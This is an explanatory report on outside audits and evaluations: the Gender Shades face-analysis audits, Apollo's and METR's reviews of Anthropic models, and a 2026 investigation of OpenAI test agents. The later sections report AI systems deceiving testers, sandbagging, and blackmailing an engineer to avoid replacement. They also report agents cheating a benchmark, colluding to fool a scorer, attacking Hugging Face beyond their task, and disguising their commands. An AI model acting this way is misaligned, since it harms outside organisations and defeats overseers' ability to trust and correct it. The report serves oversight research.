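By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that political appointees could alter or play down findings that the technology industry disliked, though nobody has produced an example of the White House changing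 one. Others thought that working closer to Trump might bring the unit more influence and money. It could gain influence with the president and still lose the confidence of everyone outside the White House.

### Britain's access to American models

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at $15 million, a smaller gap, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The former State Department official thinks $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models.

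But AISI depends on the consent of American companies, and therefore on the US government's goodwill. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Later that month Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

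A senior American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the official's account can be true only if American testers had gone first. A government might reasonably want to know about a danger in its own companies' products before a foreign government does. The delay was a problem mainly because CAISI had largely stopped publishing on American models, and AISI was the obvious government body to fill the gap.

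On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026, carrying Reuters' account) says representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Nobody has given a reason for the withdrawal. American officials may have come to value AISI's work, or they may have given way to British diplomacy or company lobbying.

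### Findings that outsiders cannot read

Secret results can still persuade the people who see them. A classified briefing may describe specific weaknesses and likely targets that no public report would contain, so it could give policy brokers such as a Treasury secretary or a cyber director more reason to act than a published score would.

Legislators, foreign governments, businesses and most critics of regulation do not receive these briefings. If the government restricts a model and cites secret tests, sceptics have only its word that the danger is real, and those who already distrust the government will give that little weight. The former State Department official argues that a ban on Chinese models without published evidence would look arbitrary to companies and allies, and that restrictions based on published tests would be more likely to survive in court.

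Publication also allows people to use a government's findings against it. Khanna quoted the Kimi K3 assessment, including its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, when he asked Lutnick how the department would prevent similar incidents. Because the DeepSeek report was public, readers could see that CAISI had claimed less than Lutnick did.

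## Audits of face analysis software, and which companies fixed it

In December 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, sent three companies a paper about their software, which guessed whether a face in a photograph belonged to a man or a woman. The paper reported that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with anyone else. Eight months later Buolamwini and a colleague tested the products again, and also tested those of two companies that the paper had left out. Few audits of AI products have both a second measurement and a comparison group, so this one comes closer than most to showing that an outside test changed what companies sold.

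### The first audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began *Gender Shades* by checking the photographs researchers used to test face analysis software. In two well-known collections, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. A product could score well on either collection and still fail for people with darker skin.

The two researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were an easy test for the software, since the politicians posed for the camera.

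The researchers labelled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. Three people, including the researchers, labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". This grouping limits the effect of a label that is one type off, which is an easy mistake when judging skin from a photograph.

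In April and May 2017 the auditors tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose software is called Face++. All three sold their software as an online service, so the auditors could test it as ordinary customers, without the special access evaluators need to test an unreleased AI model. Timnit Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, but by the time the paper came out she had joined the research division of Microsoft, one of the tested companies.

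The table shows how often each product gave the wrong answer.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates, between 6% and 12%, hid much higher rates for darker-skinned women, who appeared in 21% of the photographs but accounted for 61–72% of the mistakes. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

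Picture quality cannot be the whole explanation for the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these, Microsoft's product made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole explanation either, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

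### The second audit

The auditors followed a procedure from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to respond before telling the public. In February 2018 they published the results and named the companies. They had chosen several competitors because they thought that if one company fixed its product, the others would not want to be left behind.

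In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs. They added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the first audit. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
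|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 | 93% |
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 | 88% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 | 51% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | unknown | unknown |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | unknown | unknown |

All three named companies had released new versions. IBM's took 66 days, Microsoft's 189 and Megvii's 190. On the collection's approximately 270 darker-skinned women, IBM's mistakes fell from roughly 94 to 46 and Microsoft's from roughly 56 to 4. Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Every product still did worst on darker-skinned women, but overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The companies could improve the software for one group without making it worse for another, which made the fix easy to accept.

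### How much the comparison shows

Amazon's error rate was close to those of IBM and Megvii before the audit named them, and Kairos's was close to Microsoft's earlier rate. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, we would expect Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, to have done better. This is the main reason to think that naming a company made a difference.

But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either might have improved a great deal from an even worse start, or might always have been behind. The auditors also picked the first three companies partly for their market share and public demonstrations, and such companies may fix faults faster even without being named.

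There were also only five companies. If naming had no effect and every ranking of the five were equally likely, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten. Even a perfect split between named and unnamed companies is therefore modest evidence by itself.

The comparison is better evidence of the effect of being named than of the effect of learning about the problem, because Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, and Kairos's founder clearly had. If the audit led those two companies to make some improvements, the comparison would understate its total effect.

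It is also unclear whether the companies improved their software in general or tuned it to these photographs. Raji and Buolamwini write that no company had received the collection before the second test. However, *Gender Shades* offers the collection for download on its first page, and gives enough detail for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. IBM made its own version and used it to measure its new product. Testing the software on a new set of balanced photographs would have settled the question, and the auditors recommend this for future work.

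### What the named companies said

In its reply to Buolamwini, reproduced on the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* web page, IBM said it had already spent nine months making its software more accurate, with different training data. If so, the work began in the spring of 2017, around the time of the first test and well before IBM saw the results. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". He added that IBM had chosen to address her questions directly and to try her test.

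IBM's account calls for some caution because the company had an interest in saying it had noticed the problem by itself. If the account is true, the audit had more influence on how IBM checked and presented its new version than on its decision to build one. IBM's software also improved the least of the three. Without IBM, the evidence that the audit caused the repairs comes from two companies.

Microsoft's changes matched the audit's findings more closely. The company first told Buolamwini that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, but didn't say when. In June 2018 it announced that it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It said it made these changes in response to recent concerns about errors on women with darker skin, the weakness the audit had found.

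Megvii had not replied by early February 2018, six weeks after receiving the results, yet it cut its error rate by more percentage points than either of the other two companies. The companies' statements therefore did not indicate which one had improved most. The auditors looked only at English-language sources, so they may have missed a response from Megvii in Chinese.

IBM's own measurements show why the second outside test was needed. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of the 17% that the auditors found. IBM counted only the faces for which the software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Suppose the software makes 17 mistakes on 100 faces, and 14 of them are among the 30 faces it is least sure of. Without those 30 faces, there are 3 mistakes in 70, or about 4%. Both figures can be correct, but the lower one applies only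 to customers who discard every answer below 99% confidence.

### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon rejected the findings the day after they became public in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. He argued that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what police use the software for. He also complained that the auditors had not said what confidence level they used, and that they had tested an old version. Amazon had improved the product in November, three months after the test.

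Wood reported that the new version showed no significant difference between six ethnic groups on 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each group. In a separate test of face recognition, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million others and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold.

The point about the two tasks is correct in that an error about gender does not prove that the same software would confuse two people. Amazon's own results were harder to assess, because the post gave no error rates for gender and no separate result for darker-skinned women. Amazon may also have fixed the fault with its November update, but Wood said that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

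Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces should be checked for harmful bias, whatever its task, and that even a perfectly accurate one could be abused, for example in mass surveillance. Amazon's argument about confidence also depended on its customers following its advice. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, which used the software, said it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update.

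Twenty-six researchers then defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police (Bloomberg, *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*). They included Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon did not change its policy.

### The government's test

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would later house CAISI, published a much larger study that tested 189 algorithms, from most of the industry, on face recognition itself. This addressed the complaint that the auditors had measured the wrong task, at least for the industry in general.

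Part of the study covered one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A false positive occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rates. At those ratios, a phone that opened for 1 in 10,000 strangers when its owner was white would open for between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 when its owner was Asian or African American.

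Wood had said that Amazon would welcome work with the institute, and a government laboratory with no stake in the dispute should have been harder to dismiss than two academics. But the institute tested software that developers had submitted, and Amazon said it could not submit Rekognition. The study therefore found that unequal error rates were common but did not measure how Rekognition performed. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for almost six more months, until something other than the study led it to stop.

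### June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. In June, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

The protests explain the timing far better than the audits do. By then the first audit was more than two years old and the government's study was six months old, and neither had led Amazon to stop its sales. In the advocacy coalition framework, the protests were a shock from outside the policy subsystem.

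The audits probably helped to determine how the companies responded to the protests, because companies looking for a way to respond already faced a detailed demand about a particular product. Civil rights groups had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, and so had Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to three federal agencies. Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police had used it too. In May 2019 Buolamwini (2019) testified to a House committee, as a researcher and as someone who had experienced "erasure and bias" from such machines. Cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, near Boston, restricted or banned the technology.

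The companies' decisions about selling to police did not follow their error rates. If accuracy had been the deciding issue, Microsoft would have had the least reason to withdraw, because it had almost eliminated the fault the audits measured in 2018. Yet it stopped selling to police, while Amazon, which had the worst result in the second audit, promised only a temporary pause.

Correcting the software's errors is a separate choice from deciding whether police should have it at all. Microsoft and IBM could correct their training data while still believing that they were selling a useful product, so the correction concerned what the framework calls a secondary belief. Selling to police raised concerns about surveillance and civil liberties that a more accurate classifier could not resolve and might have made worse, since police have more reason to use software that works. Buolamwini recognised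 this from the start, warning that authoritarian governments and personal enemies could use even flawless technology. She wanted citizens to decide whether their towns should use it.

Opinion inside the companies is harder to trace. Microsoft had already called for public regulation before June 2020, and IBM also favoured some limits, so their new policies may have extended views they already held. Amazon had defended itself more publicly. In response to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, it had argued that life would be much worse if people outlawed new technology because someone might abuse it. Amazon could adopt a one-year pause without giving up that argument or accepting the audit's method.

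### Whether the repairs lasted

The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from a single day in August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini's revised version of their study, published several years later, discussed the events of 2020 but gave no newer error rates. Products like these change often, and a later version could lose an improvement without customers noticing.

Researchers now have little chance of repeating the test exactly. IBM's product is no longer available, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the portraits. According to the League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, it stopped because European data protection law now covers many of them. The League decided to release the original results from the three products instead. Others can use these to check the 2018 calculations, but they cannot run a new version of the software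 on the same faces.

Raji and Buolamwini now warn that a narrow audit can lead companies to improve only on the groups and tasks it measured. The government's study supports this concern. It found large differences in face matching more than a year after the named companies had improved at guessing gender. It does not show that their earlier repairs had failed, because it measured a different task.

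In 2019 IBM released a database of a million faces to help developers study how their software handled different kinds of people. IBM credited its "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini for informing the project, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The release also created a new problem, because the people pictured had never agreed to be in a face recognition database. The photographs came from the website Flickr, where their owners had allowed others to reuse them.

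## Outside reviews of Anthropic's models, 2025 and 2026

Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic changed the model, released it in May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the system card. At release, Anthropic had no second test comparable to Raji and Buolamwini's. They could test the companies' new software with the same photographs that had exposed the old software's faults.

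That summer, METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. METR's influence is easier to trace than Apollo's because in 2026 METR published its objections to both the original and revised reports.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to find problems that its own testers might have missed. Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. It looked for sabotage and for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), most of the tests began with a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

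Apollo reported that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other advanced model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also do badly on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying it inside or outside the company, because it schemed so often. Leicht wanted someone to attach this kind of explicit recommendation to evaluators' results.

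The snapshot schemed much more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic called the increase "highly concerning". The artificial test conditions don't explain this increase. Anthropic did partly agree with the objection that the model was just following an instruction to pursue a goal at any cost, and noted that artificial details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co.", made the real level of risk uncertain.

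### What Anthropic changed before release

Anthropic thinks most of the behaviour occurred because the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. Its own testers had seen the same weakness. When a prompt told early versions to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Other early versions gave advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

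While investigating, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It was the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes because they did not think the omission was the only cause.

Anthropic reports that the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts. When it did, the tester had usually also written the start of the model's reply. In one set of tests, the prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early versions complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

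Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the model would now behave roughly like others already on the market. The obvious criticism is that Anthropic should have asked Apollo to repeat its tests on the final model, because Apollo had found the scheming with its own methods and the public had only Anthropic's assurance that the repair had worked.

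One of Anthropic's results gives some reason to doubt that inference. In a test set in a fictional company, the model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The final version tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Earlier models did so less often. The test differed from Apollo's, and its designers had deliberately left the model no option except blackmail or accepting its replacement. But both tests used artificial settings and prompts that made the model think about its goals, so Apollo's tests might have shown that the repair was only partial.

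### How much Apollo contributed

Apollo reported the scheming, and Anthropic then worked out why it happened and what to do about it. Anthropic says Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen in the same snapshot. If so, Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem without Apollo. IBM made a similar claim about *Gender Shades*, and both claims call for the same caution. Anthropic's is somewhat easier to believe because the company described its own alarming results in detail, although those descriptions also come from Anthropic.

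Anthropic doesn't say whether its staff found the missing dataset before or after Apollo reported. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its contribution from that of the internal testers.

Apollo had a clearer effect on what the public learned. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deployment, when it could have described the problem entirely in its own words. Releasing the final model did not strictly go against that advice, because Apollo had tested an earlier version that Anthropic later changed. There is no sign that the advice delayed the release.

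### How METR reviews a risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for possible future duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that the company's deployed models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developers' wishes, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt safety research or copy itself to an outside computer.

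METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review procedure. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report, including the passages it planned to remove before publication. The team also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal critics and permission to discuss the early Opus 4 snapshot with Apollo. The team asked Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

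METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or explain, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publication, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence, and METR could not directly verify some technical estimates. It did not get employee-level access until October 2026.

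The reviewers considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR accepted the redactions in the pilot report. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden information about how its models differed, and the company added some. Readers could not see the redacted passages, but someone outside the company had read them. The public has no such assurance about the assessments that CAISI stopped publishing.

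Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read each of METR's reviews before it came out. In the 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to replace with a right to remove only sensitive details. A veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers cannot be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never came out. Anthropic used its editing power once in the 2026 reviews, when METR reworded a minor objection to reveal less about how the company had trained its models.

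### A misunderstanding about training

METR's clearest influence came from a question about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People and automated systems check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

Anthropic's pilot report relied on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In its answers to METR's list, the company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

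Anthropic acknowledged in the published report that its staff had misunderstood one another about this, and that the mistake had come to light only because of METR's questions. It added that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. It later published information in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card about how it had handled the problem in several models.

This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in Apollo's case. Anthropic changed its answer after METR questioned it, and the company had little reason to invent a story about its own confusion. But "speed up" implies that some of the changes were already planned, so METR may have affected their timing more than their content. Neither Anthropic nor METR changed its view that the overall risk was low.

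The draft report also improved in other ways. An earlier version of METR's review raised six significant objections and 17 minor ones, while the published version has three significant and nine minor. The drop understates how many objections Anthropic dealt with, since some of the remaining ones were new.

### The Opus 4.6 report before and after revision

In 2026, METR published its reviews in pairs, one judging Anthropic's original text and the other judging a revised or expected text. The table compares these reviews with the pilot. METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough for METR to reject that conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in any of the published reviews.

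| Subject of the review | Objections before revision | Objections after revision | METR's final view of the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Agreed it was very low |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Agreed it was very low but not negligible |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Agreed it was very low, but mainly on other evidence |

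METR began the first Opus 4.6 review on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version of Anthropic's report, and a companion document with the same title covers the March version.

METR withdrew two significant objections because of the revisions. The first was that Anthropic's case had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, when other stages of training could produce such goals too. The second was that Anthropic had not said clearly, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

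METR withdrew six minor objections, including complaints about two assertions that Anthropic had made without giving reasons. Another objection was that Anthropic had not considered how harmful information might spread among copies of the model used outside the company.

After these changes, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise many of the tests as artificial and behave well for that reason.

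A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model with such goals would reveal them 90% of the time if it believed the situation was real. If the model never recognises a test, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to about 1%. If it recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 8%.

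METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, though none of it was severe. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR dropped some of its other objections because of information the public cannot read. In private messages, Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, and METR dropped a complaint about that claim. In another exchange, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments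 had undiscovered problems.

METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text. METR advises readers to rely on its review of the February version, because that review assesses what Anthropic originally wrote.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026. One section covers the danger that a model could automate research and development (R&D) and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields because it knows AI research best. It argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

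By then, Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if engineers made modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

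METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this method. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result it reported. The survey's title and opening line also told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers, which may have pressured them to change their minds.

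METR had already criticised the follow-up in both versions of its March review. A second round of questions, during the May review, uncovered an error that the first had missed. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people chose the lowest answer after the follow-up and one did not answer.

METR also disputed the reasoning. It argued that a model that cannot take over research completely could still run the experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That might speed up AI development enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

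METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic that the risk was very low based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate the relevant research, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during months of public use. Anthropic's private evidence also supported the conclusion, but METR said it would not have been enough by itself.

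The expected revisions were small. METR withdrew one significant objection because it expected Anthropic to report the missing answer, and one minor objection because it expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The remaining objections concern the survey's design and the steps of the argument, and rewording cannot fix those problems.

### What stayed the same

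METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report twice, three weeks apart, and made the same nine recommendations both times, although Anthropic had revised the report in between. They include testing whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and replacing the staff survey with a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities. The identical lists show that the revisions METR credited changed only the written argument. Anthropic may not have rejected the advice, since three weeks is too short for a company to change much of its research.

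A comparison with the pilot covers a longer period and is less favourable to Anthropic. In October 2025, METR asked for better ways to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities and for more advance predictions of performance. It also warned that a model might recognise Anthropic's tests. In March 2026, METR's two main objections were that this problem weakened the evidence and that Anthropic still had little evidence of the model's upper limits. Anthropic had also dropped a useful condition from the pilot, that the low risk estimate assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but it was still missing from the 3 March version.

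None of METR's objections changed Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk, mainly because METR agreed with that estimate each time. An evaluator who thinks a conclusion is right will naturally ask for better reasons for it. These reviews therefore can't show how Anthropic would respond if METR called a model dangerous.

In August 2026, Anthropic's new risk report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic still called the risk from automated R&D low but seemed less sure of it, because the best of its task-based tests were no longer very informative. METR had made related criticisms in the spring, but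 neither account mentions METR, and Anthropic had released more capable models since then, which could explain both changes.

The August report also revealed that, for 11 months, Anthropic had failed to run its filters for biological weapons requests on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers rated its models' answers. METR's reviews had covered the sections on sabotage and automated research, and METR had said that it did not examine those on chemical and biological weapons.

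### Release decisions

Neither Anthropic nor METR describes a review that delayed a release or reversed a decision. METR's three reviews could not have delayed a release, because each began after the models it covered were public. At most, they could have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a model, which METR did not recommend.

The timing also made it easier for METR to agree. In March, its reviewers said they would have been less confident if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In the May review, METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have classed some objections as critical if the answers were not good enough. Months of safe public use are good evidence about a released model, but that evidence is not available when deciding whether to release it.

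By the time METR finished its work on automated research, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February report nor the review covered. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, had the power to request an outside review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not done so and thought it should at least ask for one next time.

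## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three months later, Anthropic gave a team of outside evaluators office space, company computers and access close to that of its own staff. In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, but it relied largely on documents and the company's answers to its questions. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, can look for some of the evidence themselves. Both companies' models had attacked other organisations before the companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, so it is hard to tell whether earlier evaluations influenced the decision much.

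### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at the company between late July and mid-August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the danger of people losing control of AI.

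OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. On 8 July it began experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Some agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and one began leaving messages there for the others.

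About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. By 11 July about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

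One agent organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents that received such work could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. This tampering was small in scale, but it matters because investigators of a future incident may have little evidence besides such transcripts.

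OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also admit that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, which is a reason to be more cautious about the report's tone than about its counts of agents and messages.

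### Whether the investigation led to OpenAI's pauses

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The outside investigators arrived nine days later, so they had no part in finding out who was responsible or in the first steps to contain the agents.

Their influence on OpenAI's later decisions is less clear. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

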